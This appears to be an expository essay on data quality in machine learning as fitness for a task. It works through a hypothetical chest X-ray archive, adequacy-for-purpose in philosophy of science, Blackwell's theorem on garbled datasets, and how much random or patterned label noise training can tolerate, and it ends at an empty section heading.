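# Data quality in machine learning as fit to the task

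## What is meant by the quality of a dataset?

In machine learning, data quality is the degree to which a dataset can support building or testing a model. Many researchers hold that a dataset is only good or bad for a particular use, although people often use the phrase to describe the records themselves, such as how many of them contain mistakes. Some researchers go further and rank a poor match between data and use as the worst fault a dataset can have. The disagreement matters most where a wrong prediction can do serious harm, as in medicine, because someone has to decide whether to rely on a dataset before the consequences are visible.

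### The parts of a dataset and of a task

Machine learning produces a program, called a model, by adjusting it to fit recorded cases, rather than having a programmer write out the rules. As a hypothetical example, a hospital holds 50,000 chest X-rays of adult inpatients. A radiologist wrote a report on each X-ray, and software later used the reports to mark each X-ray as showing pneumonia or not.

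An example is one film together with its label. The features are the model's input, here the brightness of each pixel. The label is the recorded answer, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The target is what we want to predict, which is whether the patient had pneumonia. The label can differ from the target because the radiologist can misjudge the film and the software can misread what the radiologist wrote.

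Developers normally divide a dataset into training data, which they use to fit the model, and test data, which they hold back to count the model's errors. Lease and Paritosh (2022) explain in *Data Excellence for AI* that training data defines what a model should learn, while test data provides a way to measure progress.

The training and test sets each have a distribution, the pattern of how often each kind of case occurs and how often each answer goes with it. It is easy to overlook because it isn't visible in any single record. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives an example from handwriting recognition. The US standards agency NIST had compiled a collection of handwritten digits, with training data from two thousand Census Bureau employees and test data from five hundred high school students. A test score therefore measured how well a model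 trained on the employees' handwriting could read the students'. The researchers who turned this collection into MNIST, later one of the field's standard benchmarks, mixed the two sources before splitting them again. This removed the difference between the training and test distributions, but it didn't make the digits any more like those a model might have to read elsewhere, such as on a French cheque.

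Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning*, a survey of data problems in models that run on or near devices such as phones and sensors, give the usual formal version. Write X for the features and Y for the answer, and let the pairs (X, Y) follow a distribution P. A loss function ℓ assigns a cost to each combination of predicted and true answer. The risk of a model f is its expected cost:

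R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody knows P, so developers minimise the average cost over the n examples they have:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(Xᵢ), Yᵢ)

For a given model, the average approaches the risk as n grows, provided the examples are independent draws from P. P describes the cases on which people will use the model, but the archive may come from a different distribution, so this condition may fail.

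A task here means the intended use of a dataset. It has four parts: which cases the model will be applied to, what it must predict, how serious its errors are, and where and when it will run. The cases, place and time determine the distribution of X, the choice of what to predict determines Y, and the seriousness of the errors determines ℓ. Changing any of these parts changes how the risk is defined, even if the records in the archive stay the same.

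Models can also be wrong in different ways. Suppose a model gives each film a probability of pneumonia. Discrimination is how well these probabilities rank films with pneumonia above films without it. It is often measured as the chance that a randomly chosen positive film gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in five films given a probability of 20 percent show pneumonia. If every probability from a calibrated model were halved, discrimination would be unchanged, but the model would badly underestimate how many patients are ill. If every film were given the hospital's average rate, the probabilities would match the overall frequency, but they could not be used to rank the films. Some tasks need only the ranking and some also need calibrated probabilities, so the kind of accuracy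 a task requires must be specified before a dataset can be judged by it.

### Fitness for use and its rivals

The idea that quality depends on use came to data from manufacturing. Joseph Juran was an engineer who edited the *Quality Control Handbook*, first published in 1951. The American Society for Quality's profile *Joseph M. Juran* lists the definition of quality as "fitness for use" among the ideas for which he was best known. Under that definition, the person who uses a product judges its quality.

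Philip Crosby, another quality theorist, who wrote *Quality is Free* (1979), preferred a definition that an inspector could apply. He defined quality as conformance to requirements, and expressly not as "elegance" or "goodness", according to the course notes for the University of Plymouth's *Quality Management and Safety Engineering (BSc)*. *What Does “Product Quality” Really Mean?* (Garvin, 1984) identifies five approaches to defining quality across philosophy, economics, marketing and operations management. Juran's phrase fits Garvin's user-based approach, and Crosby's fits the manufacturing-based one.

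Conformance is easy to check. A specification for the X-ray archive might require that every file opens, every image reaches a minimum resolution, each film carries exactly one of two permitted labels, and no film appears twice. A technician can check all of this in an afternoon without knowing what the films are for. But somebody chose those requirements, presumably with a use in mind. Conformance and fitness roughly coincide as long as that use stays the same. If a second team uses the archive for a different purpose, the files still pass every check, but passing no longer shows whether they are fit for that purpose.

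Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied Juran's definition of quality to data. They defined data quality as "data that are fit for use by data consumers", and because this definition makes consumers the judges of quality, they surveyed them. They first collected 179 attributes from 25 people who used data in industry and 112 business students with work experience. They then mailed a shortened list of 118 to 1,500 alumni of an American MBA programme, and 355 returned usable ratings of each attribute's importance. Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, reduced the list to 20 dimensions. Two rounds of card sorting with 30 more people reduced these to 15, in four categories.

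Intrinsic quality covers accuracy, objectivity, believability and reputation. Contextual quality, which depends on the user's task, covers relevancy, timeliness, completeness, an appropriate amount of data, and the value the data add. The other two categories are representation, which includes whether the user can interpret the figures, and access. At one investment firm that tried the scheme, managers had believed their databases were perfect, by which they meant accurate. Their users pointed out that some data arrived too late for the work, and that files did not specify the currency of sums or whether they were in thousands or millions.

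Wang and Strong expected completeness to be grouped with accuracy in the card sorting. Of the 18 people in the first round, four put it there and twelve put it with relevancy. The twelve seem right, because whether anything is missing depends on what the data is needed for. The same is true of the amount of data, and both ended up in the contextual category.

Wang and Strong still treated part of quality as intrinsic, meaning that data have it "in their own right". Respondents rated "accuracy" and "correct" as the two most important attributes, though accuracy came fourth when Wang and Strong averaged related attributes into dimensions, behind believability, value added and relevancy. The survey is decent evidence that people who work with data mean more by quality than correctness. But it measured what American business graduates cared about in the 1990s, with a response rate of 24 percent,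 and it doesn't measure which faults do the most damage to a model.

Computing also has a blunter rule, "garbage in, garbage out", which dates from the 1950s. The warning is sound, but it leads people to look for faults only in the input itself and gives them no reason to worry about flawless input that belongs to another problem. *Datasets* argues that the proverb understates and somewhat misrepresents the role of data, because a dataset is also part of how practitioners formulate their problem. Anyone who trains a model on the X-ray labels has chosen, perhaps without noticing, to predict what a piece of software would extract from a radiologist's report, which may or may not be close to predicting pneumonia. A high test score will not show whether it is close if the test labels come from the same software. Lease and Paritosh make the general point that the usual scores measure how well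 a model fits a dataset, but not how well the dataset fits the real problem.

### Two claims about quality

Two claims grow out of this, and it is easy to slide from one into the other.

The relativity claim holds that a dataset is not good or bad in itself, only suited or unsuited to a task. It is close to a consensus. Belgoumri and colleagues found context-dependence to be one of the few common threads in most of the many definitions of data quality, and they gave a reason for it: calling something good is a normative judgement, which nobody can make without an objective. (Whether one dataset could nonetheless beat another for every objective is a further question.)

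The mismatch claim, which is stronger than the relativity claim, is that people can usually manage wrong labels, class imbalance (one answer being much rarer in the data than another) and small size, while the central failure is mismatch, a systematic difference between what the data contain or record and what the task requires. This is an empirical claim about how often repairs work and how much harm remains when they don't, so experiments might settle it. One can accept the relativity claim and reject this one, for instance by holding that wrong labels do more harm than anything else in most of the tasks people care about.

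The mismatch claim is hard to state. Belgoumri and colleagues split distribution mismatch into attribute skew, where the sampling favours some inputs over others, and label noise, where some labels are wrong. Under this definition a wrong label is itself a mismatch, so it makes no sense to ask whether wrong labels or mismatch matters more. To keep the claim meaningful, we have to distinguish random errors from errors that follow a pattern. If the software misreads one report in twenty regardless of how the film looks, the label noise is random. If it mostly misreads the reports on the sickest patients, the noise is systematic, and the archive differs from the task in a consistent way. The line between random and systematic noise is not sharp, and someone could defend the mismatch claim too easily by counting every harmful fault as a mismatch.

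Practitioners have said things that sound like both claims. In *Will the Bad Data Please Stand Up?*, a chapter of the *Bad Data Handbook* (2012), Janert cited the hikers' saying that there is no bad weather, only the wrong clothing. He did not think "bad data" existed either, "only inappropriate approaches". Some datasets need more work because of missing values, background noise or awkward file formats, but he thought these problems were not fundamental and could be overcome with enough effort. This supports the half of the mismatch claim about manageable faults, though it is a working analyst's conviction, not a measurement. The relativity claim locates the fault in the pairing of data and use, whereas Janert locates it in the approach. His view seems to assume that a better approach is always available, which may not be true for some pairings.

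Corso (2025), in *What Makes 'Good' Data?*, is closer to the relativity claim. He writes that good data "depends entirely on context" and must be right for the problem at hand. Even with class imbalance, one use may call for balancing the classes and another for deliberately leaving them alone. But he also says that models fail in production because of four faults that he and his colleagues repeatedly find: redundancy, class imbalance, mislabelled examples and poor coverage of unusual cases. Two of these are among the faults considered manageable under the mismatch claim, so his experience, taken at face value, counts against that claim. He may not be a neutral source, however. Besides being a professor at the University of Michigan, he co-founded Voxel51, which sells tools for finding such faults, and his post ends by inviting readers to try one. Neither he nor Janert compares the damage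 from mismatch with the damage from noise, which would be necessary to prove the mismatch claim.

### One archive, three uses

Suppose three parties now ask for the 50,000 X-rays. No single grade for the archive could answer them all.

The hospital's own radiology department wants a model that sorts adult films to put the most likely cases of pneumonia first. The films in the archive come from the same wards and machines as the films the model will sort. A radiologist will still read every film, so a mistake by the model would delay a diagnosis rather than cause a missed one. Because the model only has to rank films, it needs discrimination but not calibration. The archive contains wrong labels, but it may well be good enough for this task.

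A group of clinics wants to find pneumonia in children, but the archive has no children in it. Having specialists correct all 50,000 labels by hand would not change that. If pneumonia is rarer among children visiting a clinic than among adults in hospital, the model's predicted probabilities would probably be too high for the children, even if its ranking carried over to their smaller chests.

The third request comes from an agency that has to test a finished product before approving it. The agency won't train anything on the films. It will grade the product's answers against the labels, so the errors that the radiology department could tolerate will now cause it to mark correct answers wrong. If the software got 5 percent of the labels wrong, a flawless product would score 95 percent, and a product that reproduced the software's mistakes would score higher.

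## Can one dataset be better than another for every use?

The hospital's X-ray archive could serve its own radiology department and still fail the children's clinics and the testing agency. This fits the claim that data quality is relative to the task, but one dataset could still be better than another for every use. If a software fault scrambled a fifth of the archive's labels at random, most people would call the result worse without asking about its intended use. Given some assumptions, they would be right. A theorem from the 1950s gives the exact condition under which one dataset can be called worse than another regardless of purpose, though few pairs of datasets meet it.

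### Judging data by what they are for

In *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, the philosophers of science Bokulich and Parker (2021) defend the relativity claim for scientific data in general. They take data to be records of the results of interacting with the world during an inquiry. Suppose an observer finds 35 millimetres of water in a rain gauge and writes "35" in a log. The number represents the depth of water in the gauge and, by convention, the rain that fell there. Wind carries some rain past the gauge, so the figure probably understates the rainfall. A meteorologist who corrects for wind and gets 41 millimetres has made what philosophers call a data model, which is a dataset, graph or equation produced by processing other data.

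Bokulich and Parker reject two older views of data, one of which is the mirror view, in which data simply reflect reality and better data reflect more of it. They object that people make data by using instruments and making choices, so we have to check, rather than assume, how much we can learn about the world from a record.

The set-theoretic view goes back to the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who in 1962 described models of data as abstract mathematical structures that scientists compare with the equally abstract structures of a theory. This leaves out how the data relate to the world. Bas van Fraassen, a later philosopher in this tradition, imagined drawing a graph of the deer population in Princeton. He argued that, for him, asking whether a theory fits the graph is the same as asking whether it fits the deer, because the graph is his own representation of the deer. Bokulich and Parker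 answer that scientists routinely distinguish the two, for instance whenever they correct a dataset. The meteorologist doesn't believe the figure of 35, because she knows it is too low, but she can still use it to conclude that more than 10 millimetres fell.

Bokulich and Parker propose to judge data by adequacy for a purpose. A dataset is adequate in a given instance if using it would achieve the purpose, or very likely would. Suppose that adding up a year of gauge readings gives a total within 8 percent of the truth. The readings are adequate for someone who needs the total to within 10 percent, but inadequate for someone who needs it to within 5 percent. If the second person also has wind records and a reliable correction formula, however, the same readings may give her a total that accurate. Bokulich and Parker treat this as another kind of adequacy, relative to the user's resources.

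Their main scientific example is a reconstruction of global temperature over the past 11,300 years by Shaun Marcott and colleagues. The team combined published temperature records from 73 sites, inferred from fossils, sediments and ice cores, and generated 1,000 versions of each record to reflect uncertainty about dates and temperatures. The team wanted to know how unusual recent temperatures are. The records were weak for that purpose because coarse resolution and uncertain dates smooth out short warm spells, which makes the present look more exceptional than it is. So the team ran artificial data with known short swings through the same procedure, measured how much of the variation disappeared, and revised their estimate. The revised estimate put recent temperatures above those of about 72 percent of the period, compared with 82 percent in the standard reconstruction. The smoothing would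 have mattered much less to someone interested only in the slow trend over thousands of years.

A large systematic error can be harmless. To test whether an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, a geologist may want to know whether the impact and the extinction happened at the same time. A dating method that is several million years off will still answer this if it shifts both dates by the same amount. The task needs only the gap between the dates, which the data get right, so a defender of the mismatch claim can fairly say that there is no mismatch here and so no counterexample. But this means that the size of an error alone is not enough to identify a mismatch.

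The approach comes from earlier work on scientific models, such as climate simulations. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, points out that scientists usually know a model is false in places because they simplified it on purpose. Trying to confirm the whole model therefore makes little sense, and a good fit with past observations can lead people to trust it where they shouldn't. Scientists can instead test whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose. Adequacy depends on the purpose, the thing modelled, the user, the method and the circumstances together. A model with very accurate equations can fail to explain anything to a user who finds them too complicated, and a forecasting model can fail because it amplifies errors that are common in the estimates fed into it. Engineers who had to compare many water policies for the Rhine delta within a few years wanted a model that was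 fast as well as accurate enough.

Parker also distinguishes between succeeding once and being very likely to succeed whenever a certain kind of user works in a certain way under certain conditions. High-stakes uses need the second kind of adequacy. She adds that the required likelihood of success can depend on how important the purpose is.

### Information quality

Statisticians have put a similar idea into a formula. Kenett and Shmueli (2014), in *On information quality*, define information quality, or InfoQ, as the potential of a dataset to achieve a specific goal by a given method of analysis. Slides from JMP, which makes statistical software, cite the two statisticians for this expression:

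InfoQ(U, f, X, g) = U(f(X | g))

Here X is the dataset, g the goal, f the method of analysis applied to X in pursuit of g, and U a measure of the result's utility. For the radiology department, X is the archive, g is to rank the most likely pneumonia cases first, f might be a neural network, and U could be the model's discrimination on new films. If the department later decided to give patients probabilities, U would have to measure calibration as well, and the archive's information quality could fall even though the films were the same.

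In *On Information Quality*, a June 2013 talk to the Royal Statistical Society's journal club, Shmueli (2013) asked how much the audience would pay for various sets of eBay auctions, including all camera auctions in 2008, all camera auctions in 2015 (then still in the future), auctions for every kind of item in January 2012, and a sample from all items in 2012. Nobody can name a sensible price without a goal. A seller setting a reserve price for a camera would presumably want recent camera auctions, while an economist comparing markets would want the range of items.

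Kenett and Shmueli propose eight dimensions for assessing information quality in practice. Five of them are the data's resolution, their structure, how well data from different sources have been combined, whether the data are still relevant when used, and how far the findings generalise. The sixth, chronology of data and goal, covers, for example, whether a forecaster will have the data in time to make the forecast. The seventh, construct operationalization, is turning an idea such as "illness" into something one can record. The eighth is how well the analyst communicates the results. Several of these dimensions overlap with the contextual category that Wang and Strong found in their survey.

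The formula yields no number until somebody chooses U, and the eight dimensions require judgement. The score it defines applies to a combination of data, goal, method and utility, so a dataset can score lower than another under one method and higher under a different one. Comparing the datasets themselves requires removing the effect of the method, for instance by assuming that every user makes the best possible use of their data.

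### Blackwell's theorem

David Blackwell, an American mathematician and statistician, worked out that comparison in the early 1950s. Let θ be the condition a user wants to know, such as which disease a patient has. Let A(s | θ) be the probability that source A yields the record s when the condition is θ, and B(t | θ) the probability that source B yields the record t. A decision problem consists of the prior probability of each condition, a list of possible actions, and the loss from each action under each condition. One source is at least as good as another for a decision problem if the lowest expected loss a user can achieve with it is no higher than with the other.

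Now suppose somebody takes each record s from A and replaces it with a random record t, drawn with probability G(t | s). The draw may depend on s but not on anything further about θ. This is called garbling. B is a garbling of A if some rule G satisfies

B(t | θ) = Σₛ G(t | s) · A(s | θ)

for every record t and condition θ. Blackwell's theorem is that A is at least as good as B for every decision problem exactly when B is a garbling of A.

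One half of the proof is short. If B is a garbling of A, a person who has A can apply the garbling herself and then act as B's best user would. She can therefore always do as well as that user, and may do better by using A directly.

For the other half, each source can be written as a table of probabilities, with a row for each record and a column for each condition. Mixing two garbling rules gives another garbling rule, so the tables one can make by garbling A form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also in the set. If B is not a garbling of A, its table lies outside this set, and a flat surface separates it from the set. The coefficients of that surface can serve as payoffs in a decision problem where a person with B does better than anyone with A could. So if neither of two datasets is a garbling of the other, each is better than the other for some decision problem.

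In a small example, three conditions are equally likely. Dataset A records only whether the condition is 3, and dataset B records only whether it is 1.

When asked "is it condition 3?", a user of A is always right. A user of B can safely answer "no" when the record reads "1", which happens a third of the time. Otherwise conditions 2 and 3 are equally likely and she has to guess, so she is right in 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3 of cases. When the question is "is it condition 1?", B is the better dataset. Neither dataset is a garbling of the other. B's records distinguish condition 1 from condition 2, but A's record is the same for both, so no random process applied to A can tell them apart.

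A person with no data could match the two-thirds score by answering "no" every time, so B adds nothing if all errors count equally. But suppose that missing condition 3 carries a loss of three units and a false alarm a loss of one. Without data, the best policy is to answer "yes" every time, for an average loss of 2/3. With B, a user can answer "no" whenever the record reads "1" and "yes" otherwise, which halves the average loss to 1/3. The same data can therefore be worthless for one task and useful for another, even when the question is the same.

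If each record in B is flipped with a probability of 20 percent, whatever the condition, the corrupted version is a garbling of B, so it can't beat clean B at any task. The table below gives the highest share of right answers that a user could reach. The last column shows a different kind of corruption, in which the only errors are that half of the cases of condition 2 are recorded as "1".

| Question | A | B | B with 20% random errors | B with errors only in condition 2 |
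|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it condition 3? | 100% | 67% | 67% | 83% |
| Is it condition 1? | 67% | 100% | 80% | 83% |

Random errors left B no better for the first question and worse for the second, so B is worse in a sense that does not depend on the task. The same is true of datasets degraded in other ordinary ways, such as rounding figures, deleting a column, merging two categories or discarding a random half of the examples. An ideal user has no reason to prefer a dataset degraded in such ways to the original for any task.

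The errors in the last column, however, depend on the true condition in a way that clean B did not record, so they carry new information. A user who knows the pattern can answer "is it condition 3?" correctly 83 percent of the time with the faulty data, against 67 percent with the clean data. Similarly, wind distorts the rain gauge's reading for a meteorologist who wants the rainfall, but Bokulich and Parker note that a colleague who already knows the rainfall could use the same reading to estimate the wind. Systematic errors that depended only on something the clean dataset already recorded would add no information, so introducing them would still be a garbling and could not help any user.

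The table also bears on the mismatch claim. For the question about condition 1, B with a fifth of its records wrong is still better than a flawless A, because A lacks the distinction the task needs. B keeps this advantage until a third of its records are wrong, when its user can do no better than answer "no" every time. So in this example, moderate noise does less harm than a missing distinction, and heavy noise does just as much. Experiments are needed to show how much noise real datasets contain and how well real methods handle it.

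### What the theorem assumes

Blackwell assumes an ideal user who knows how often each record appears under each condition, including the rate and pattern of any errors. She works out the best response to every record, however many there are, without spending any time or money.

An ideal user allows for the errors in a dataset, but people who download one often don't. In the version of B with 20 percent random errors, a third of the records that read "1" are wrong, because cases of conditions 2 and 3 outnumber those of condition 1. Someone who took the file at face value would be certain that all of those records were correct.

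Real users can also do better with data that an ideal user would rank lower. Bokulich and Parker accept that data of high accuracy and resolution will be adequate for a broad range of purposes, as the theorem suggests. But a person who needs an answer by tonight may get it from a coarse dataset and not from a fine one that takes a week to process, and someone looking for regional changes in rainfall may see them more easily in data without city-level detail. The same can be true of learning algorithms, which also have limits, and experimenters have found cases where supposedly worse data helped a language model. These cases don't contradict Blackwell, because his ideal user could coarsen the fine data instantly.

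His ranking also depends on which conditions one lists. Removing patients' ages from a dataset does no harm if age has no bearing on the listed conditions, but it may ruin the dataset once somebody adds a condition that age helps to predict. The theorem compares data only by the decisions they support, so it does not address objections to using fabricated or unlawfully obtained data.

### When the makers and users of data are strangers

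To judge whether data are adequate for a purpose, someone has to know both the purpose and how the data were produced. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues against Bokulich and Parker that adequacy for purpose can be a poor tool for evaluating data when the people who generate the data are separate from the people who use them. She uses an example from microbiome bioinformatics and proposes distinguishing three meanings of "data model".

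Microbiome researchers study communities of microbes, such as those in the human gut, largely by sequencing the DNA in a sample. Software then turns the sequences into a list of microbes and their amounts. That software involves choices that suit some purposes better than others, such as whether to keep a rare sequence, which may come from a rare microbe or from a reading error. In BioTechniques' interview *Michael Weinstein on the reproducibility of microbiome data*, Weinstein explains that one common method discards more rare sequences and so loses some real ones, while another keeps more and so lets in some spurious ones. He thinks it is hard to call either method correct because the choice depends on the user's goals. Someone searching for a rare pathogen would probably want the second method, but if a colleague ran the first one years earlier and published only the resulting table, the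 pathogen may be missing from it.

Another choice is what to count. Some programs report each microbe's share of the DNA, and others its share of the organisms. If a sample contains equal numbers of two species, and one has a genome twice as long as the other's, the first kind of program will report roughly 67 percent for the longer-genome species and 33 percent for the other, while the second will report 50 percent for each. According to the Center for Microbiome Innovation's *Pondering Problems in Probing Profilers* (2021), such differences can produce very different results from a single dataset, and researchers have often ignored the distinction.

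Users of a dataset often can't find out which choices its makers made for them. *Metagenomics tools employed in microbiome research, 2018-2023, per peer-reviewed publications* (2024) was meant to document how assumptions varied across the tools in current use, but published papers report their methods too inconsistently for that. In a survey of more than 700 microbiome researchers, *A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse* (2025), many reported trouble with metadata, the records of how data were collected and processed. The makers, in turn, can't foresee every use that others will have for data in a public archive.

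One could reply that a dataset can be adequate for a purpose even if nobody can tell that it is. Parker gives a similar reply to the related worry that evaluators of climate models will often remain unsure whether a model is adequate for long-term predictions. She calls that "an unfortunate epistemic reality" and suggests looking for an easier purpose that the model can be shown to serve. This reply defends adequacy as an account of what makes data good, but it does little to defend adequacy as a practical tool, which is what Wallis attacks.

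A better reply starts from the history of the data. Bokulich and Parker argue that datasets have something like an ancestry, because people repeatedly correct, combine and filter them, and that the metadata should state the original purpose and the later changes. With that record, someone can use the data without ever meeting the person who made them. In one of Bokulich and Parker's examples, engineers used data from the motion sensors on the Mars rover Curiosity to keep it upright. Geoscientists later recalibrated the data to estimate how gravity changed as the rover climbed Mount Sharp, and inferred that the rock underneath was not dense enough to have ever been buried under five kilometres of sediment. The engineers had not planned for this use, but the geoscientists knew enough about the instruments to judge whether the data suited it.

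Blackwell's theorem suggests keeping the least processed version of a dataset when its makers don't know who will use it. Anyone with the original sequences can run either method for handling rare ones, but someone with only the finished table can't undo the choice of method. However, Extinct's *Data, Text & Simulation*, a blog post on Bokulich's earlier work about fossils, explains that very pure fossil data are very unreliable because they come with all the biases of the fossil record. An expert can correct for those biases, but a newcomer may not know they exist, so makers need to publish the unprocessed records with an account of how they arose.

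Microbiome research has only partly met that condition. *Microbiome data management in action workshop*, a report on a 2024 meeting in Atlanta, describes successful use of reporting guidelines for human microbiome studies but finds that limited adoption of data standards still hampers reuse. In practice, Wallis's objection holds for datasets that lack the documentation.

Any rival standard would probably do no better there, though. A user who asked for accurate data instead of adequate data would still have to know what the data should describe accurately, since an accurate account of the DNA in a sample does not accurately describe the organisms. In *Beyond the microscope*, a philosophical study of how researchers measure microbial diversity, Potiron (2025) likewise stresses that they need to define the purpose of a measurement clearly.

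## When can errors in the labels be overcome?

Unlike the ideal user in Blackwell's theorem, most training algorithms treat every label as correct. They can still learn the right answers if the errors are random and not too frequent, because the correct labels then outweigh the wrong ones. Fairly simple algebra shows how many errors training can tolerate, how much extra data they require, and why more data does not overcome certain other errors.

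### Errors that fall at random

Suppose each label has two possible values and flips with probability η, whatever the film looks like and whichever label is correct. Let p be the true chance that a patient with certain features has pneumonia. A positive label can arise in two ways: the patient is ill and the label stayed as it was, or the patient is well and the label flipped. The observed chance of a positive label is therefore

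q = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p

When η is below one half, q rises with p and is above one half exactly when p is. A model that fitted the noisy labels perfectly would therefore rank patients in the correct order, and anyone who acts on the more likely answer would make the same decisions as with clean labels. At η = 1/2, q is one half for every patient, so the labels carry no information.

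When a fraction η of the labels is flipped, the gap between any two patients' apparent chances shrinks to 1 − 2η times its true size. With a fifth of the labels flipped, for example, true chances of 0.9 and 0.1 appear as 0.74 and 0.26. The random error in an estimated frequency falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so a gap half as wide takes about four times as many examples to detect. The data needed therefore grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)².

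| Labels flipped | How a true chance of 0.9 appears | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.74 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.66 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.58 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.54 | 100 times |
| 50% | 0.50 | no amount is enough |

By this estimate, the archive of 50,000 X-rays would be as useful as about 18,000 correctly labeled ones if a fifth of its labels were flipped, and about 2,000 if two fifths were.

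These multiples assume that both answers are about equally common among the patients being compared. When an outcome is rare, label errors increase the amount of data needed much more. If 1 percent of patients have a disease and a fifth of all labels flip, false positives far outnumber the real cases. Telling a slightly riskier group from a slightly safer one then takes roughly 46 times as much data as it would with correct labels, compared with 2.8 times when both answers are about equally common.

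Random label noise also distorts calibration, even when it preserves the ranking. Suppose that missing a case is three times as bad as a false alarm, so it is best to treat everyone whose chance of disease exceeds 25 percent. If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, a patient with a 25 percent chance of disease has a 35 percent chance of being labelled as having it, so the cut-off for a model trained on those labels should be 35 percent. A clinic that applied the 25 percent cut-off to the model's output would treat everyone whose true chance was above about 8 percent.

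### More than two answers

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, extended an older result for two answers to any number K. Assume that a share α of the labels is wrong and that the wrong ones spread evenly over the other K − 1 answers. If pₖ is the true chance of answer k, the observed chance is

qₖ = α/(K − 1) + (1 − αK/(K − 1)) pₖ

The factor in front of pₖ is positive as long as α is below (K − 1)/K, so the most likely answer stays the most likely. With two answers this limit is one half, as before. With ten it is 90 percent, because the wrong labels are spread over nine answers. Priebe and colleagues proved that below the limit certain neural networks approach the lowest achievable error rate even if nobody knows α. The proof covers networks whose estimates converge on the observed frequencies as the dataset grows without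 bound, so it doesn't give the amount of data a real project would need.

The 90 percent limit explains a surprising result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017). For every correctly labelled image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the experiment added up to 100 images with labels drawn at random from the ten digits. With 100 added, about ten of the random labels are right by chance, so about 11 labels in 101 were correct and 89 percent were wrong, just under the limit. The correct digit had 10.9 percent of the labels and each wrong digit had 9.9 percent. A convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, still classified 91 percent of clean test images correctly. A perceptron, a far simpler model, classified about 40 percent correctly.

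This does not quite justify careless labelling. Rolnick and colleagues added random labels without replacing any correct ones, and they found that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining wrong ones. The network also needed more examples as the share of random labels grew. To reach 90 percent accuracy, it needed 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. Counting the random labels, that is 22,000 examples against 510,000, or 23 times as many. The correct digit's lead shrank from one part in 11 to one part in 51, for which the square law predicts an increase of about 21 times.

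With 2,500 clean labels, Rolnick and colleagues found that accuracy was essentially the same whether the random labels went onto repeated copies of the same images or onto new images. This suggests that the network did not depend on in effect taking a vote among the labels on copies of each image.

The limit drops when wrong labels concentrate on one other class. If every mislabelled 3 is labelled 4, every mislabelled 4 is labelled 5, and so on, the correct label is no longer the most common one for each digit once half the labels are wrong, however many digits there are.

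With only two possible labels, even lower rates of label error can mislead a model if one kind of error is more common than the other. Suppose 10 percent of healthy patients get a positive label and 40 percent of ill patients get a negative one. If p is a patient's chance of disease, the chance of a positive label is q = 0.1 + 0.5p, which exceeds one half only when p exceeds 0.8. A model that picks the more likely label would therefore call a patient with a 79 percent chance of disease healthy. By a formula that Priebe and colleagues take from the older work, the model's error rate could be up to four times the lowest achievable, although neither kind of label error reaches 50 percent.

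### Correcting for known error rates

Anyone who knows the two rates can undo the distortion. Let a be the share of truly negative cases with a positive label, and b the share of truly positive cases with a negative label. Then q = a + (1 − a − b)p, and so

p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b)

With the rates above, a model output of 0.45 corresponds to a true chance of (0.45 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.7. With more than two possible answers, the error rates form a matrix, and the analyst inverts the matrix.

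The most direct way to measure the label error rates is an audit. Specialists relabel a random sample of cases and count how often the old label was wrong, separately for ill and healthy patients. The sample has to include cases with negative labels, because auditing only the positive ones cannot reveal missed illnesses.

Audits are small, and the correction magnifies their errors. Suppose the specialists find 100 patients with pneumonia, of whom the archive had missed 40. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 50 percent. At 30 percent, the output of 0.45 corrects to 0.58, and at 50 percent it corrects to 0.88. Noisier labels make the problem worse, because the correction then divides by a smaller number.

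An easier method uses cases whose true answer is beyond doubt. If every patient in some set who had a completely opaque lung also had pneumonia, the share of those patients with a negative label is an estimate of b. The estimate is good only if the labels are wrong as often for obvious cases as for subtle ones. The correction relies on the same assumption, since it applies one pair of error rates to every patient.

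### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose the assumption fails. In one group of patients, 60 percent of true cases of a disease never reach the records, perhaps because these patients see specialists less often, and nobody gets a false diagnosis. For this group q = 0.4p, so a patient with a 0.9 chance of disease has only a 0.36 chance of a recorded diagnosis. Since q cannot exceed 0.4 in this group, a model that picks the more likely label will never diagnose anyone in it. If the records for everyone else are complete, the model will also rank a patient outside the group with a 0.4 chance of disease ahead of the patient with a 0.9 chance.

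Collecting more records of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. With 100 patients like this one, the estimate would be 0.36 give or take 0.09, and with a million it would be 0.36 give or take 0.001.

Someone who knew about the missing 60 percent could divide by 0.4 and recover 0.9. But the records would look the same if the disease really were 60 percent rarer in this group, so that knowledge has to come from outside the records, such as from an audit of the group. An audit of the whole population could easily miss the problem, because if the group has a tenth of all the true cases, the overall miss rate is 6 percent, which looks harmless. Missing cases concentrated in one group are systematic label noise, and so a form of mismatch.

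Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, compared different patterns of label error. They generated artificial points belonging to up to ten classes, flipped labels according to various rules, and trained a small neural network on them. When the flips were uniform, the network stayed accurate up to about the error rate that the theory predicts as the limit. When the flips fell mostly on points far from any boundary between classes, which are the clearest cases, accuracy dropped significantly with only 10 or 20 percent of labels wrong. Even if the average error rate is low, most of the labels in one region can be wrong, and the network then learns a false boundary around that region. Several methods designed to cope with label noise also lost accuracy.

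Oyen and colleagues expect real labeling errors mostly where the features are ambiguous, as with a blurry image or contradictory biomarkers. If so, their worst case is unusual, and annotators' unintentional errors are probably closer to the kind that can be overcome. But the patient with a 0.9 chance of disease and no diagnosis was mislabeled for some other reason, since the signs were clear.

### The dispute over automatically checked answers

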